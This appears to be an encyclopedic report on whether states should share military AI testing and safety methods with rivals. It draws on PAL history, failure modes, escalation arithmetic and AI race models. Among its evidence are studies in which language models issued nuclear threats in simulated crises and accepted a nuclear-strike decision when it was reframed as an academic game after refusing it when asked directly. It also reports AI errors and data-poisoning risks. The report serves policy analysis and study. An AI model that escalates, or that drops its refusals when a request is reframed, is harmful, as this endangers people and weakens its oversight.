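# Sharing military AI safety and assurance methods with rival states

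## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Sharing military AI safety methods with rival states is a proposed policy under which one military power helps another make its AI-enabled weapons and command systems less likely to fail or act without orders. The motive is self-interest, because an accident on either side can start a war that neither government wants. Most of the published proposals come from the United States and concern sharing with China or Russia. They follow a Cold War precedent, in which American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorized code. In this report, the sharing state is the one that gives the knowledge, and the recipient is the rival that receives it.

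### A drone and a patrol boat

Suppose states A and B dispute a stretch of sea, and a crisis has drawn ships from both into it. A flies an armed drone whose software matches the camera picture to one of the types of vessel in its training images. Toward evening, one of B's patrol boats with a new crane on its deck comes out of heavy spray. The software labels it a missile boat preparing to fire. An operator on shore has a few seconds to object but does not, and the drone sinks the boat.

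B's government has dead sailors and no way to inspect the drone. A's leaders may have ordered the attack, a local commander may have exceeded his orders, or the software may have made a mistake, and B would want to respond differently in each case. A's foreign ministry says it was a mistake, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. Gaps in A's testing have harmed B, and the proposal's premise is that B might have been better off helping A, its rival, find those gaps before the crisis.

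Military AI includes more than armed drones. Recognition software labels what sensors detect. Navigation software steers a vehicle around obstacles, sometimes after the radio link is lost. Decision-support software is less directly involved in the use of force. Its possible tasks include spotting threats, analysing sensor data, identifying objects and evaluating courses of action, according to an analysis of AI and nuclear forces in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. The term "autonomous weapon" usually means one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles, among the systems with autonomous functions that the United States and others have fielded for decades.

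People also make mistakes in identifying targets, so the standard for machines to beat is not high. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), cites a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties to misidentified targets. The commissioners expected good recognition software to reduce such errors, but whether it does depends on how the software fails.

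### How these systems fail

The software in the example failed because the scene differed from its training data. A recognition model fits a rule to examples, and that rule is not guaranteed to work in conditions the examples didn't cover, such as spray, dusk and unfamiliar cranes. Engineers call this brittleness. It is hard to spot from outside because the model may give a wrong label with high confidence.

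Someone could also have caused the error deliberately. Imbrie and Kania, in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), list corruption of training data, cyber intrusion and exploitation of a model's brittleness among the attacks that AI systems remain vulnerable to. A third party that wanted A and B to fight could use such an attack to cause the error.

The operator had a few seconds to respond and saw a missile boat on the screen. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, which is called automation bias. Imbrie and Kania cite John Hawley's study of the Patriot on the risks of pairing humans with machines in this way. The Patriot is a highly automated air-defence missile whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. A human approval step therefore gives less protection than it appears to when the human has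 neither the time nor the information to disagree.

The remaining type is action outside orders. An intruder or a mutinous officer may operate the drone without authority, or change its settings so that it attacks vessels its commanders meant to spare. The drone may also do something nobody instructed it to do, such as following a target past the line where its patrol should end. NSCAI adds that the AI systems of two militaries may meet on the battlefield and react to each other in ways that no one has tested. Neither side can easily study this alone, because A can test its drone against its own boats and decoys but does not have B's software to test it against.

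These failures need different remedies. A coded lock would stop the intruder, but it would not have saved the patrol boat, because an authorized crew was operating the drone that sank it.

### What testing and assurance do

Test and evaluation means the trials and measurements a military uses to find out what a system does and where it fails. For A's drone, the testers would first list the waters, light, weather and classes of ship it is meant to handle. They would collect images from across those conditions, including some the developers had never seen, and count how often the model labelled harmless boats as threats and threats as harmless. They would also try to fool the model, and record how often operators working under time pressure caught its wrong labels.

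This is expensive because it takes so many trials. To support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the software mislabels no more than one patrol boat in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,700. The result holds only for the conditions from which they drew the trials, and a substantial change to the software can force them to start again. NSCAI notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing when a revision changes how a system operates.

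Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave as intended in its stated conditions of use. The argument connects test results to a decision, such as allowing a drone to fly only in certain waters, by day, and with a specified amount of time for the operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a standard record for each military model that lists the assessments made, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. It wants the record before the government awards a contract because it argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

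Testing does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish measuring a risk from setting a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act to reduce it. As an example of a threshold, they cite the upper limit of roughly 100 deaths a year per million people that Chauncey Starr, an American engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed for nuclear power. AI has no comparable agreed threshold. A sharing state could therefore teach a recipient to measure its drone's errors very well, and the recipient could field the drone despite a high error rate.

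Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies use the word "safety". In systems engineering, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. In AI, the term has become mixed up with alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions, and with capability in general. The distinction matters when a state considers helping a rival, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may simply give the rival a better weapon.

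Competition gives every military a reason to do less of this work. Testing takes months and money now, while its benefit is preventing a later accident, and part of the harm from an accident would fall on the other side. Commanders who believe that the rival will field its drones next spring will expect another winter of trials to leave them behind. NSCAI expected such pressure to push states toward new and untested systems, and toward designs that react faster and so leave less time for human oversight. It cited Russia as a military already willing to take such risks, since it had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in Syria. Khlaaf and West see the same pressure in the United States, where they argue that talk of an arms race with China has served to justify lower safety thresholds than defence engineers used to accept. Imbrie and Kania note that bureaucratic hurdles and the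 difficulty of testing may instead slow adoption.

### Where the proposal came from

Imbrie and Kania's 2019 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, set out to identify measures in AI safety and security that the United States, China and Russia might find feasible and mutually beneficial. The measures were meant to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and provide safeguards against inadvertent escalation. This is broader than sharing techniques, since transparency about policy transfers no engineering knowledge. Imbrie and Kania also stated the main objection to their idea, which is that collaboration may make machine learning more reliable and so allow a competitor to deploy military systems "more quickly and effectively". They called for a balance between benefits and drawbacks but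 did not claim to have found one. They left for others to study how much each country's military cares about reliability when it fields a weapon, although much of the case for sharing depends on it.

The idea took shape a year later, in 2020, when Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of the National Security Commission, called for a "Permissive Action Link (PAL) for AI". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites the remark in his history of nuclear safety assistance. The Commission's recommendations to Congress in that period focused mostly on allies. In the interview that became CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, Matheny discussed a working group with allies on AI collaboration and interoperability, a senior official to coordinate AI in national security, and war games. The PAL analogy extended the discussion to rivals, because the PAL is the standard example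 of a safety device that one enemy described to another.

By 2021 the idea had become an official recommendation, though a narrower one than later summaries suggest. NSCAI asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to fund research on features that would stop unauthorized people from using sophisticated autonomous weapons or reprogramming them by changing key parameters. It said the United States could, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia and China, or potentially with other countries. The stated aim was to prevent proliferation and loss of control. Such features would work much like a PAL, protecting against intruders and mutinous officers but not against brittleness or operators who place too much trust in what the system displays.

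In an endnote, the commissioners said it was unclear whether AI has any equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that reduces the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system". If one appeared, they wanted sharing to be decided case by case. (The endnote also dates the sharing of PALs to the 1970s; Ding places it in 1961–1963.) The condition is hard to meet because, while a lock on a warhead doesn't change its range or yield, a recognition model that no longer mistakes patrol boats for missile boats also performs better in war.

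For the ordinary failures, NSCAI recommended that the United States use its security dialogue with Russia, and a new one with China, to stress that unsafe systems could cause escalation and that rigorous testing was necessary. It argued that both rivals were likely to field systems less thoroughly tested than American ones. Its evidence was that Russia and China had published nothing like the Pentagon's directive, and that their procedures were secret "if they exist at all". This evidence was thin, as NSCAI half conceded with that wording, because secrecy is a poor guide to whether procedures are good or bad.

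RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) offers a more cautious version of the proposal. It repeats the PAL argument, that a country may want to keep its competitors safer for its own sake, but recommends that Americans probably avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more open to technical work between rivals, but only in selected areas, such as research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols. Khlaaf and West regard the parallel between nuclear weapons and AI, the proposal's starting point, as largely unfounded, partly because AI is a decision-support or automation function and not itself a weapon. If they are right, there is no single device to share, and what remains to share is how to test each system for each use,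 which is slower work.

### How it differs from arms control and hotlines

Arms control limits what weapons a state may have or how it may use them, whereas sharing safety methods does not restrict the recipient's arsenal and may even make it work better. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* explains why some people prefer to work on safety: militaries will not give up non-nuclear autonomous weapons that react faster than people, so the next best aim is to make those weapons behave predictably, and norms for testing them before deployment are conceivable. The two approaches also differ in verification. NSCAI opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons partly because inspectors would need short-notice access to the weapons' code, which no state is likely to grant. A state can share a testing method without inspectors, but without them it may never learn whether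 the recipient used it.

A hotline carries messages between governments. After the patrol boat attack, it would let A tell B within minutes that the attack was a mistake, but B would still have to decide whether to believe it. Better testing would make the attack less likely in the first place. The two can support each other. NSCAI suggested weapons that produce records of their operation that outsiders could authenticate, for use in arms control inspections. Such a record would also give A evidence to offer B during the call, though a military might well refuse to hand it over in the middle of a crisis.

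Statements of principle are related to sharing methods, but governments find them easier to issue. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing would need to be backed by concrete measures, including safety standards and oversight mechanisms. Sharing methods is one way to supply such measures to a rival that has accepted the principles but lacks the practices to implement them.

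Anyone who proposes this policy first has to show that the sharing state gains. B is safer if A's drone stops mistaking patrol boats for missile boats, but A may respond by flying more drones, closer to B's coast, with fewer people watching them. The help may also cause capability leakage, meaning any gain in the recipient's military power or in its knowledge of the sharing state's weaknesses. To explain how to test a recognition model against deception, B's engineers have to describe deceptions that work, and some of those deceptions may work against B's own drones. A also has to want the help. It would be taking advice about its weapons from the state most likely to face them, and its officers could reasonably ask whether B had included anything it hadn't disclosed.

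## Why a state may gain when its rival's military AI is controllable

A weapon is controllable if it acts only on its commanders' orders, and if they can stop it after it has started and later find out what it did and why. A rival has a stake in this because an error could affect it too.

### From a malfunction to a war

After it loses its patrol boat, B's government is still several steps from a war. It must first conclude that the sinking was deliberate and that it can't wait for an inquiry, perhaps because its other boats are within range of more of A's drones and may not survive the night. It then fires on the ship that controls the drones. A's leaders know they never ordered the first attack, so they see B's strike as unprovoked, or at least disproportionate, and hit back. Once sailors have died on both sides, it matters much less whether the first shot was a mistake.

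In an invented example, A's systems have a one-in-five chance each year of causing a serious incident. B interprets half of such incidents as deliberate and answers half of those with force before it knows more. One in five of the resulting exchanges grows into a major clash. The yearly chance of an accidental major clash is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result, so help can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the software's error rate.

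Better testing makes an unintended attack less likely, and a coded lock does the same for attacks caused by an intruder. The ability to recall drones helps after an attack has happened. If one of state A's drones sinks a ship belonging to state B, A can't undo the sinking, but it can order every other drone home within minutes, and B can watch them turn round on radar. That is better evidence of a mistake than a statement from the foreign ministry, because A gives up its patrol to provide it. If a drone has lost its radio link and carries on hunting, B would take its next attack as confirmation that the first was deliberate.

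A credible account of what happened makes B less likely to see it as intentional and gives B a reason to wait. The account has to reach B through a channel, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow used in this way during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to an article on AI and confidence-building in War on the Rocks (2026). It also has to be backed by evidence, which is hard to supply, as the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows. The strike killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Pentagon was using an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in the campaign, and critics soon blamed AI for the deaths. Eighteen days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former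 military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans instead. An outsider choosing between these versions has to trust unnamed people or the government that carried out the strike. The two countries were already at war, so a misreading couldn't start one, but B would face the same choice with its boats still in range.

Making weapons more reliable can make a state's claim of an accident less credible. If B knows that A's drones hardly ever make mistakes, it has good reason to think that the one that sank its boat was following orders. If, for example, testing cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 20 to 14 per cent, but the chance that B judges an incident deliberate rises from 50 to about 71 per cent, the chance of a clash stays about the same. This is an argument for sharing record-keeping methods along with testing methods, because a military that has fewer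 accidents will need more proof that any given incident was one.

### Evidence from a real ship and from simulated crises

The best-known recent case is an American error. War on the Rocks states without qualification that in spring 2026 Washington and Beijing came close to war because of an intelligence report that AI had got wrong. The claim comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September. The fullest retelling is The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from a Chinese ship's manifest, together with classified signals intelligence. The chatbot's answer, which was wrong, was that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst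 wrote this up as an intelligence report and sent it to others.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that the second step put the error into the standard format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Four people told CNN that the military then moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials rechecked the report shortly before the operation, learned how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

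This account rests on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source judged that the episode "almost started a war", but a boarding is some way short of war, and China never had to decide how to interpret one. The sources do describe the first steps that could lead to a conflict, in which an AI error passed through several people before anyone checked it. They also say the operation was successfully recalled, which was possible because the people carrying it out could be told to stop. China would have gained from better American procedures in this case, whereas most proposals have America teaching its rivals.

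The people who passed the report along behaved much as experiments would predict. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Military users have less time than most to check results. According to The Indian Express, intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI is itself putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

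Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models choose moves from a numerical scale of escalation, on which 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1000 is strategic nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats. Actual nuclear use was less common, though the models were often willing to use tactical weapons, and strategic nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, both times because of a rule that simulates accidents by randomly pushing some moves higher than the player intended. It had chosen 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, in one case and 950, a final nuclear warning, in the other.

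Because the designer sets that rule, the two cases don't show how often real accidents happen. They do show that an accident is most dangerous when the players have already escalated far, since a small further step is then enough to cause a catastrophe. The study also found that losing models never made even a symbolic concession. It suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A model with that habit would advise B's government poorly on the night of the sinking. War on the Rocks warns about this use, in which AI drafts the options and people choose among them.

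The framing of a question also affects how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has nine models play a game in which two fictional nations compete for a resource. In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0, which is a pass, to 10, a nuclear launch that destroys the opponent and wins the game. Only one side has nuclear weapons. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt, to isolate its effect on the tenth-round choice. While designing the game, they found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. All nine were willing to play when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A military that tested an AI adviser only with direct questions could therefore greatly overestimate its caution.

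The players in both studies are language models, so neither study shows whether a human government would believe a rival that said its drone had malfunctioned. Much of the case for sharing safety methods depends on whether it would, and for now that case relies on reasoning and Cold War experience with other weapons.

### When an enemy's bad weapons are useful

If the two states fight deliberately, B will benefit from the flaws in A's drones. A drone that mistakes trucks for tanks wastes missiles on trucks. If a painted tarpaulin can fool the recognition model, B can protect a real missile boat with a cheap decoy, and A's commanders may distrust the drones so much that they leave them on deck. If B had spent the previous five years helping A's engineers find those flaws, it would be losing ships to weapons it had helped improve.

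A's control over its drones may hurt B even before a war starts. Suppose A wants B's patrols out of the disputed sea. If A's drones might sink anything, A can threaten little short of a massacre, and it may hesitate because it can't predict the consequences. If the drones stay inside a set area, hold fire until ordered and return when called, A can turn back a few boats a day and stop when B yields. Coercion depends on being able to stop, because B has no reason to comply if the attacks will continue anyway. Recall and geographic limits therefore make the drones more useful for coercion as well as safer.

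Some advocates of sharing overlook this conflict of interest. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that accidents with military AI benefit nobody. They say accidents could harm civilians, escalate crises, or turn the public against military AI and so slow its adoption. The last reason makes sense for the United States and its allies, but many people in Washington would welcome slower adoption by China.

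The objection that a state benefits from flaws in its rival's weapons is convincing for weapons that miss their targets, but much less so for weapons that act when their owner wants them to do nothing. Imbrie and Kania cite Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, able to navigate autonomously, that Russia was reportedly planning to deploy by 2027. The United States would be better off if a Poseidon failed to detonate in a war, but it could be the first victim if one strayed from its patrol in peacetime. A state also can't choose to keep only the flaws that help it, since the brittleness that makes a rival's drone overlook a destroyer may also make it sink a ferry.

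### Properties that prevent accidents and properties that win battles

B can, however, choose which properties of a weapon to help with, and these differ in how much they contribute to avoiding accidents and to fighting.

| Property | Main effect in a crisis | Main effect in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Commanders can stop an attack that nobody ordered | Modest; commanders can redirect weapons |
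| Authorization | Intruders and mutinous officers cannot fire | Little, and it may delay a shot |
| Geographic limits | A drone does not follow a target across a line | Little, and some targets escape |
| Logs | Investigators can show who ordered what | Engineers can study misses and correct them |
| Accuracy | Fewer attacks on harmless vessels | More hits on enemy vessels |
| Resistance to deception | Third parties find it harder to provoke a clash | Enemy decoys stop working |

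The top four rows are the natural candidates for sharing and the bottom two are the hard cases, though accuracy involves two kinds of error. A recognition model gives each vessel a score, and the drone treats anything above a set score as a threat. If A raises that set score, the drone will attack fewer patrol boats but let more missile boats through, making it safer but slightly worse at fighting. Training the model on better images can reduce both kinds of error, making the drone safer and deadlier. B could comfortably urge A to raise the set score, but A's navy may see little reason to do so.

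### An illustrative sum

The following invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose B's help cuts the yearly chance of an accidental clash from 1.0 to 0.7 per cent, and that B would lose 100 units in a clash. The expected gain is 0.003 × 100, or 0.3 units a year. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a deliberate war is 2 per cent, and that B would lose 10 more units in it against an enemy with more reliable AI. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 units a year, so B gains overall by sharing. If the chance of war is 4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4 units and sharing leaves B worse off. The gain and loss are equal when the chance of war is 3 per cent.

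More generally, sharing benefits a state when the reduction in the chance of a clash, multiplied by the loss from a clash, exceeds the chance of war multiplied by the extra loss that sharing would cause in it. The result therefore depends on which properties the shared methods improve. If B shares only locks and recall procedures, and these add 2 units to its wartime losses instead of 10, the break-even chance of war rises to 15 per cent, provided that they prevent as many clashes. An accidental clash between nuclear powers might also cause a loss far greater than 100 units. If that loss were 200 units, and sharing again added 10 units to B's wartime losses, the break-even chance would be 6 per cent.

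This calculation leaves out, among other things, any effect of the help on the chance of war. Suppose B would lose 100 units in a deliberate war too, or 110 if the help has made A's weapons more reliable. Suppose also that A, trusting its weapons more, becomes slightly more willing to fight, which raises the yearly chance of deliberate war from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. B's expected yearly loss from deliberate war then rises from 2.00 to 2.31 units, which more than offsets the gain of 0.3. The calculation also omits any territory or fishing grounds that B may lose to coercion without a war.

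No one could measure the inputs to this calculation either. Cutting the annual risk of an accidental clash from 1.0 to 0.7 per cent means three fewer clashes in a thousand years, so no government could tell from its own experience whether the help worked. The risks of accidental clashes and deliberate war tend to rise together, because a crisis brings armed drones and patrol boats close to each other when deliberate war is most likely. A government that stopped sharing whenever it put the risk of war above 3 per cent might withdraw its help just when accidents were most dangerous. The calculation also ignores what A learns about B's weapons from the help, and it assumes that A will not fly more drones once each flight is safer.

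## What cheaper safety does to a race

If B helps make each of A's drone patrols safer, A may fly more of them. Economists call this risk compensation, taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety regulation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peltzman found that drivers largely offset their cars' safety improvements by driving more dangerously.

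RAND applies the argument to China, warning that sharing the AI equivalent of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials once had a similar fear that nuclear locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. In the military case, RAND worries about systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable. A military that would otherwise keep such systems out of service might be reassured enough to use them where a failure could start a crisis.

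Suppose A flies 100 patrols a year and 4 per cent of them end in an accident, so B can expect four accidents. If B's help halves the rate, the expected number falls to two, but if A responds by flying 300 patrols, it rises to six. Expected accidents exceed the original four once A more than doubles its patrols. If the rate falls only to 3 per cent, A needs to fly just over a third more patrols to cancel the gain. This assumes that all accidents are equally bad. If the extra patrols fly closer to B's coast, B may be worse off well before A doubles its patrols, even with the rate halved.

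On the roads, drivers usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that most measured safety improvements reduce harm, and Surf Wiki's *Risk compensation*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, describes the effect as usually small compared with the benefit. Both summarize other people's studies, and the effect is hard to measure. Police records cover only drivers who crashed, and simulator volunteers are in no danger. Drivers may also take years to adjust, so an early study can miss part of the effect. The main exception in *Notes on risk compensation* is NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where the evidence for a large offset is especially strong.

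### How much the user was holding back

A commuter and a racing driver differ in how much they would gain by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* models this with a single developer. Other people supply an amount of safety work, S, and the developer then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C + k, where k is how much better it is to have no system than to suffer the catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no system if S is below k.

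When k is 1, a developer that does one unit of safety work deploys nothing, so there is no risk. With two units it deploys a system of capability 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops to 61 per cent. With four units it chooses capability 3, and the chance is 47 per cent. Safety work reduces the risk of each unit of capability, so the developer deploys a more capable system, and in this model the increase in capability is large enough to raise the overall risk.

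The result changes if the developer has no use for capability above a ceiling of 3. Eight units of safety work then raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 69 per cent, and thirty raise it to 90 per cent. Aviation has been in both situations. Early safety improvements led to more crashes in total, because almost nobody would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once airlines were flying about as much as customers wanted, further improvements mostly saved lives.

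The effect of safety help therefore depends on how much fear of accidents is holding the recipient back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that such fear was holding AI developers back much, in which case making AI safer would do little to speed them up. Its author agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but expected them to show more as systems become more dangerous.

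### A race with one winner

Competition gives a developer another reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 to 1, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

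Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. It stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with enmity 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.5, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster.

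If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), again up to a limit of 1. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any capability. This matters for safety help because such help tends to reveal something about capability. However, in the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

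In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, making safety slow teams down less does no harm if the change applies to every team. If each unit of safety slows a team half as much, the leader can double its safety and still win. The teams can't respond by deploying something they had been holding back, because they are all already trying to build the same AI.

### When only the laggard's safety gets cheaper

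Sharing safety methods with a rival reduces the speed it gives up for each unit of safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume this loss is the same for all teams, but their two-team race is easy to extend. Let the leader have capability 1 and the laggard 0.64, so that Δ is 0.36, and let enmity be 0.6. Each unit of safety slows the leader by one unit of speed and the laggard by k units. The leader sets its safety first, the laggard responds, and the leader wins ties.

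To overtake, the laggard must now keep its safety just under (s − Δ)/k. It prefers to stay behind if this is no greater than (1 − e)s. Rearranging, the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is

s = Δ / [1 − (1 − e)k].

When k is 1, this is Δ/e, as before. Suppose the laggard starts with poor methods and a k of 1.5, and the leader then shares its own methods, which brings k down to 1.

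| | Before the help | After it, leader unchanged | After it, leader responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Highest safety at which the laggard keeps pace | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Speed of both (score) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Winner | Leader | Laggard | Leader |
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 46% | 40% |

At first the help does what its advocates want, letting the laggard keep pace with a safety of 0.54 instead of 0.36. But that is good enough to win, so the leader cuts its own safety to stay in front, and the laggard must cut too to keep up. Both end up faster and less safe. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the laggard's from 0.36 to 0.24, so the help leaves even its recipient worse off.

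The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the leader's advantage were 0.6 or more, the leader could keep full safety after sharing. At maximum enmity, sharing would change nothing, because the laggard would already give up all its safety to win. If k fell below 0.25, the leader would do better to stop competing and let the laggard win with full safety.

The example leaves out the main benefit of helping A, because it counts only accidents caused by the winner and A's drones will patrol whether or not A leads. When losers can also cause a disaster, *Information in risky technology races* recommends paying more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Most American proposals would instead have the leader share its knowledge with its rivals.

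### States that can wait

A military can also leave a dangerous system in the laboratory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that have this option. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it moves up one level with probability α. It then chooses whether to deploy a system, which can be any version up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win. Deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying one level below the limit causes one with a smaller probability, δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1, and winning leaves it unchanged. If neither state ever wins or causes a disaster, each state's payoff falls by less than e.

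Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which both states follow the same rule, based only on current knowledge levels, and they report the one with the lowest overall risk. In one example α is 25 per cent, δ₁ is 5 per cent and enmity is 0.3, and the leader is at level 2 with the laggard at level 1. If deploying at the limit carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the cautious version. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. (In between, the laggard waits but the leader does not.)

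With these choices put back into the model, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent when δ₀ is 22 per cent. If safety research cuts δ₀ to 16 per cent, the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if it cuts δ₀ to 6 per cent, the overall chance is about 6 per cent, still above the original 4 per cent.

Their first proposition gives conditions for this pattern when the states are level. The less capable version must have an intermediate chance of working, and the risk of deploying below the limit must be low enough. Under these conditions, reducing δ₀ from above a certain threshold to below it makes the overall risk jump, while every further reduction lowers the risk. They found the same result for a race with a leader and a laggard in numerical calculations over a wide range of values, but did not prove it.

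The threshold rises with enmity, because bitter rivals deploy at their limit even when doing so is very dangerous. Safety help is therefore less likely to backfire between enemies than between states that mildly distrust each other. This favours sharing with a hostile rival, although higher enmity never makes the race safer.

Help may also raise the laggard's general knowledge. The second proposition covers this case when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and technical progress is either very slow or very fast. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the performance of the less capable version. If this product is high, the laggard takes the risk of deploying the version it has, and catching up makes the race safer. If the product is lower but still above 2δ₁, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If it is at or below 2δ₁, neither state deploys until the technology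 is safe.

Stafford and colleagues advise that it may sometimes be better to hold back safety research until it can reduce the risk substantially, or to work on a less potent version of the weapon. For A's drone, this could mean first improving the version that waits for an operator's approval, since a safer version that acts without approval might tempt A's navy to use it.

### Erosion, backfire and the speed of safety research

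A model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, summarized in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, suggests that help with safety rarely backfires completely. In the model, competing developers choose a level of performance p, and s(p) is the most safety they can have at that level. A more capable system brings a higher benefit if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough raises s(p), and the developers respond by increasing p to outcompete each other.

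In the model, this can erase the whole benefit. It raises total risk above its earlier level only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the rule that decides the winner takes a particular mathematical form, which Modeling Cooperation judges highly unlikely in practice. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result, probably in part because they model a few distinct versions of the technology, so a small improvement can make a state switch from one version to the next. Real procurement is somewhat like this, since a navy either approves a class of drone or does not.

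Developers may also be near a performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk, and they help most among developers who care least about safety, because those developers are already at the boundary. Similarly, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that under many conditions it is better to subsidize the less safety-conscious competitor, meaning the one that thinks a disaster would be less harmful.

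Recent models add the pace of safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose their speed of development, between 0 and 1, at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate below 1. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

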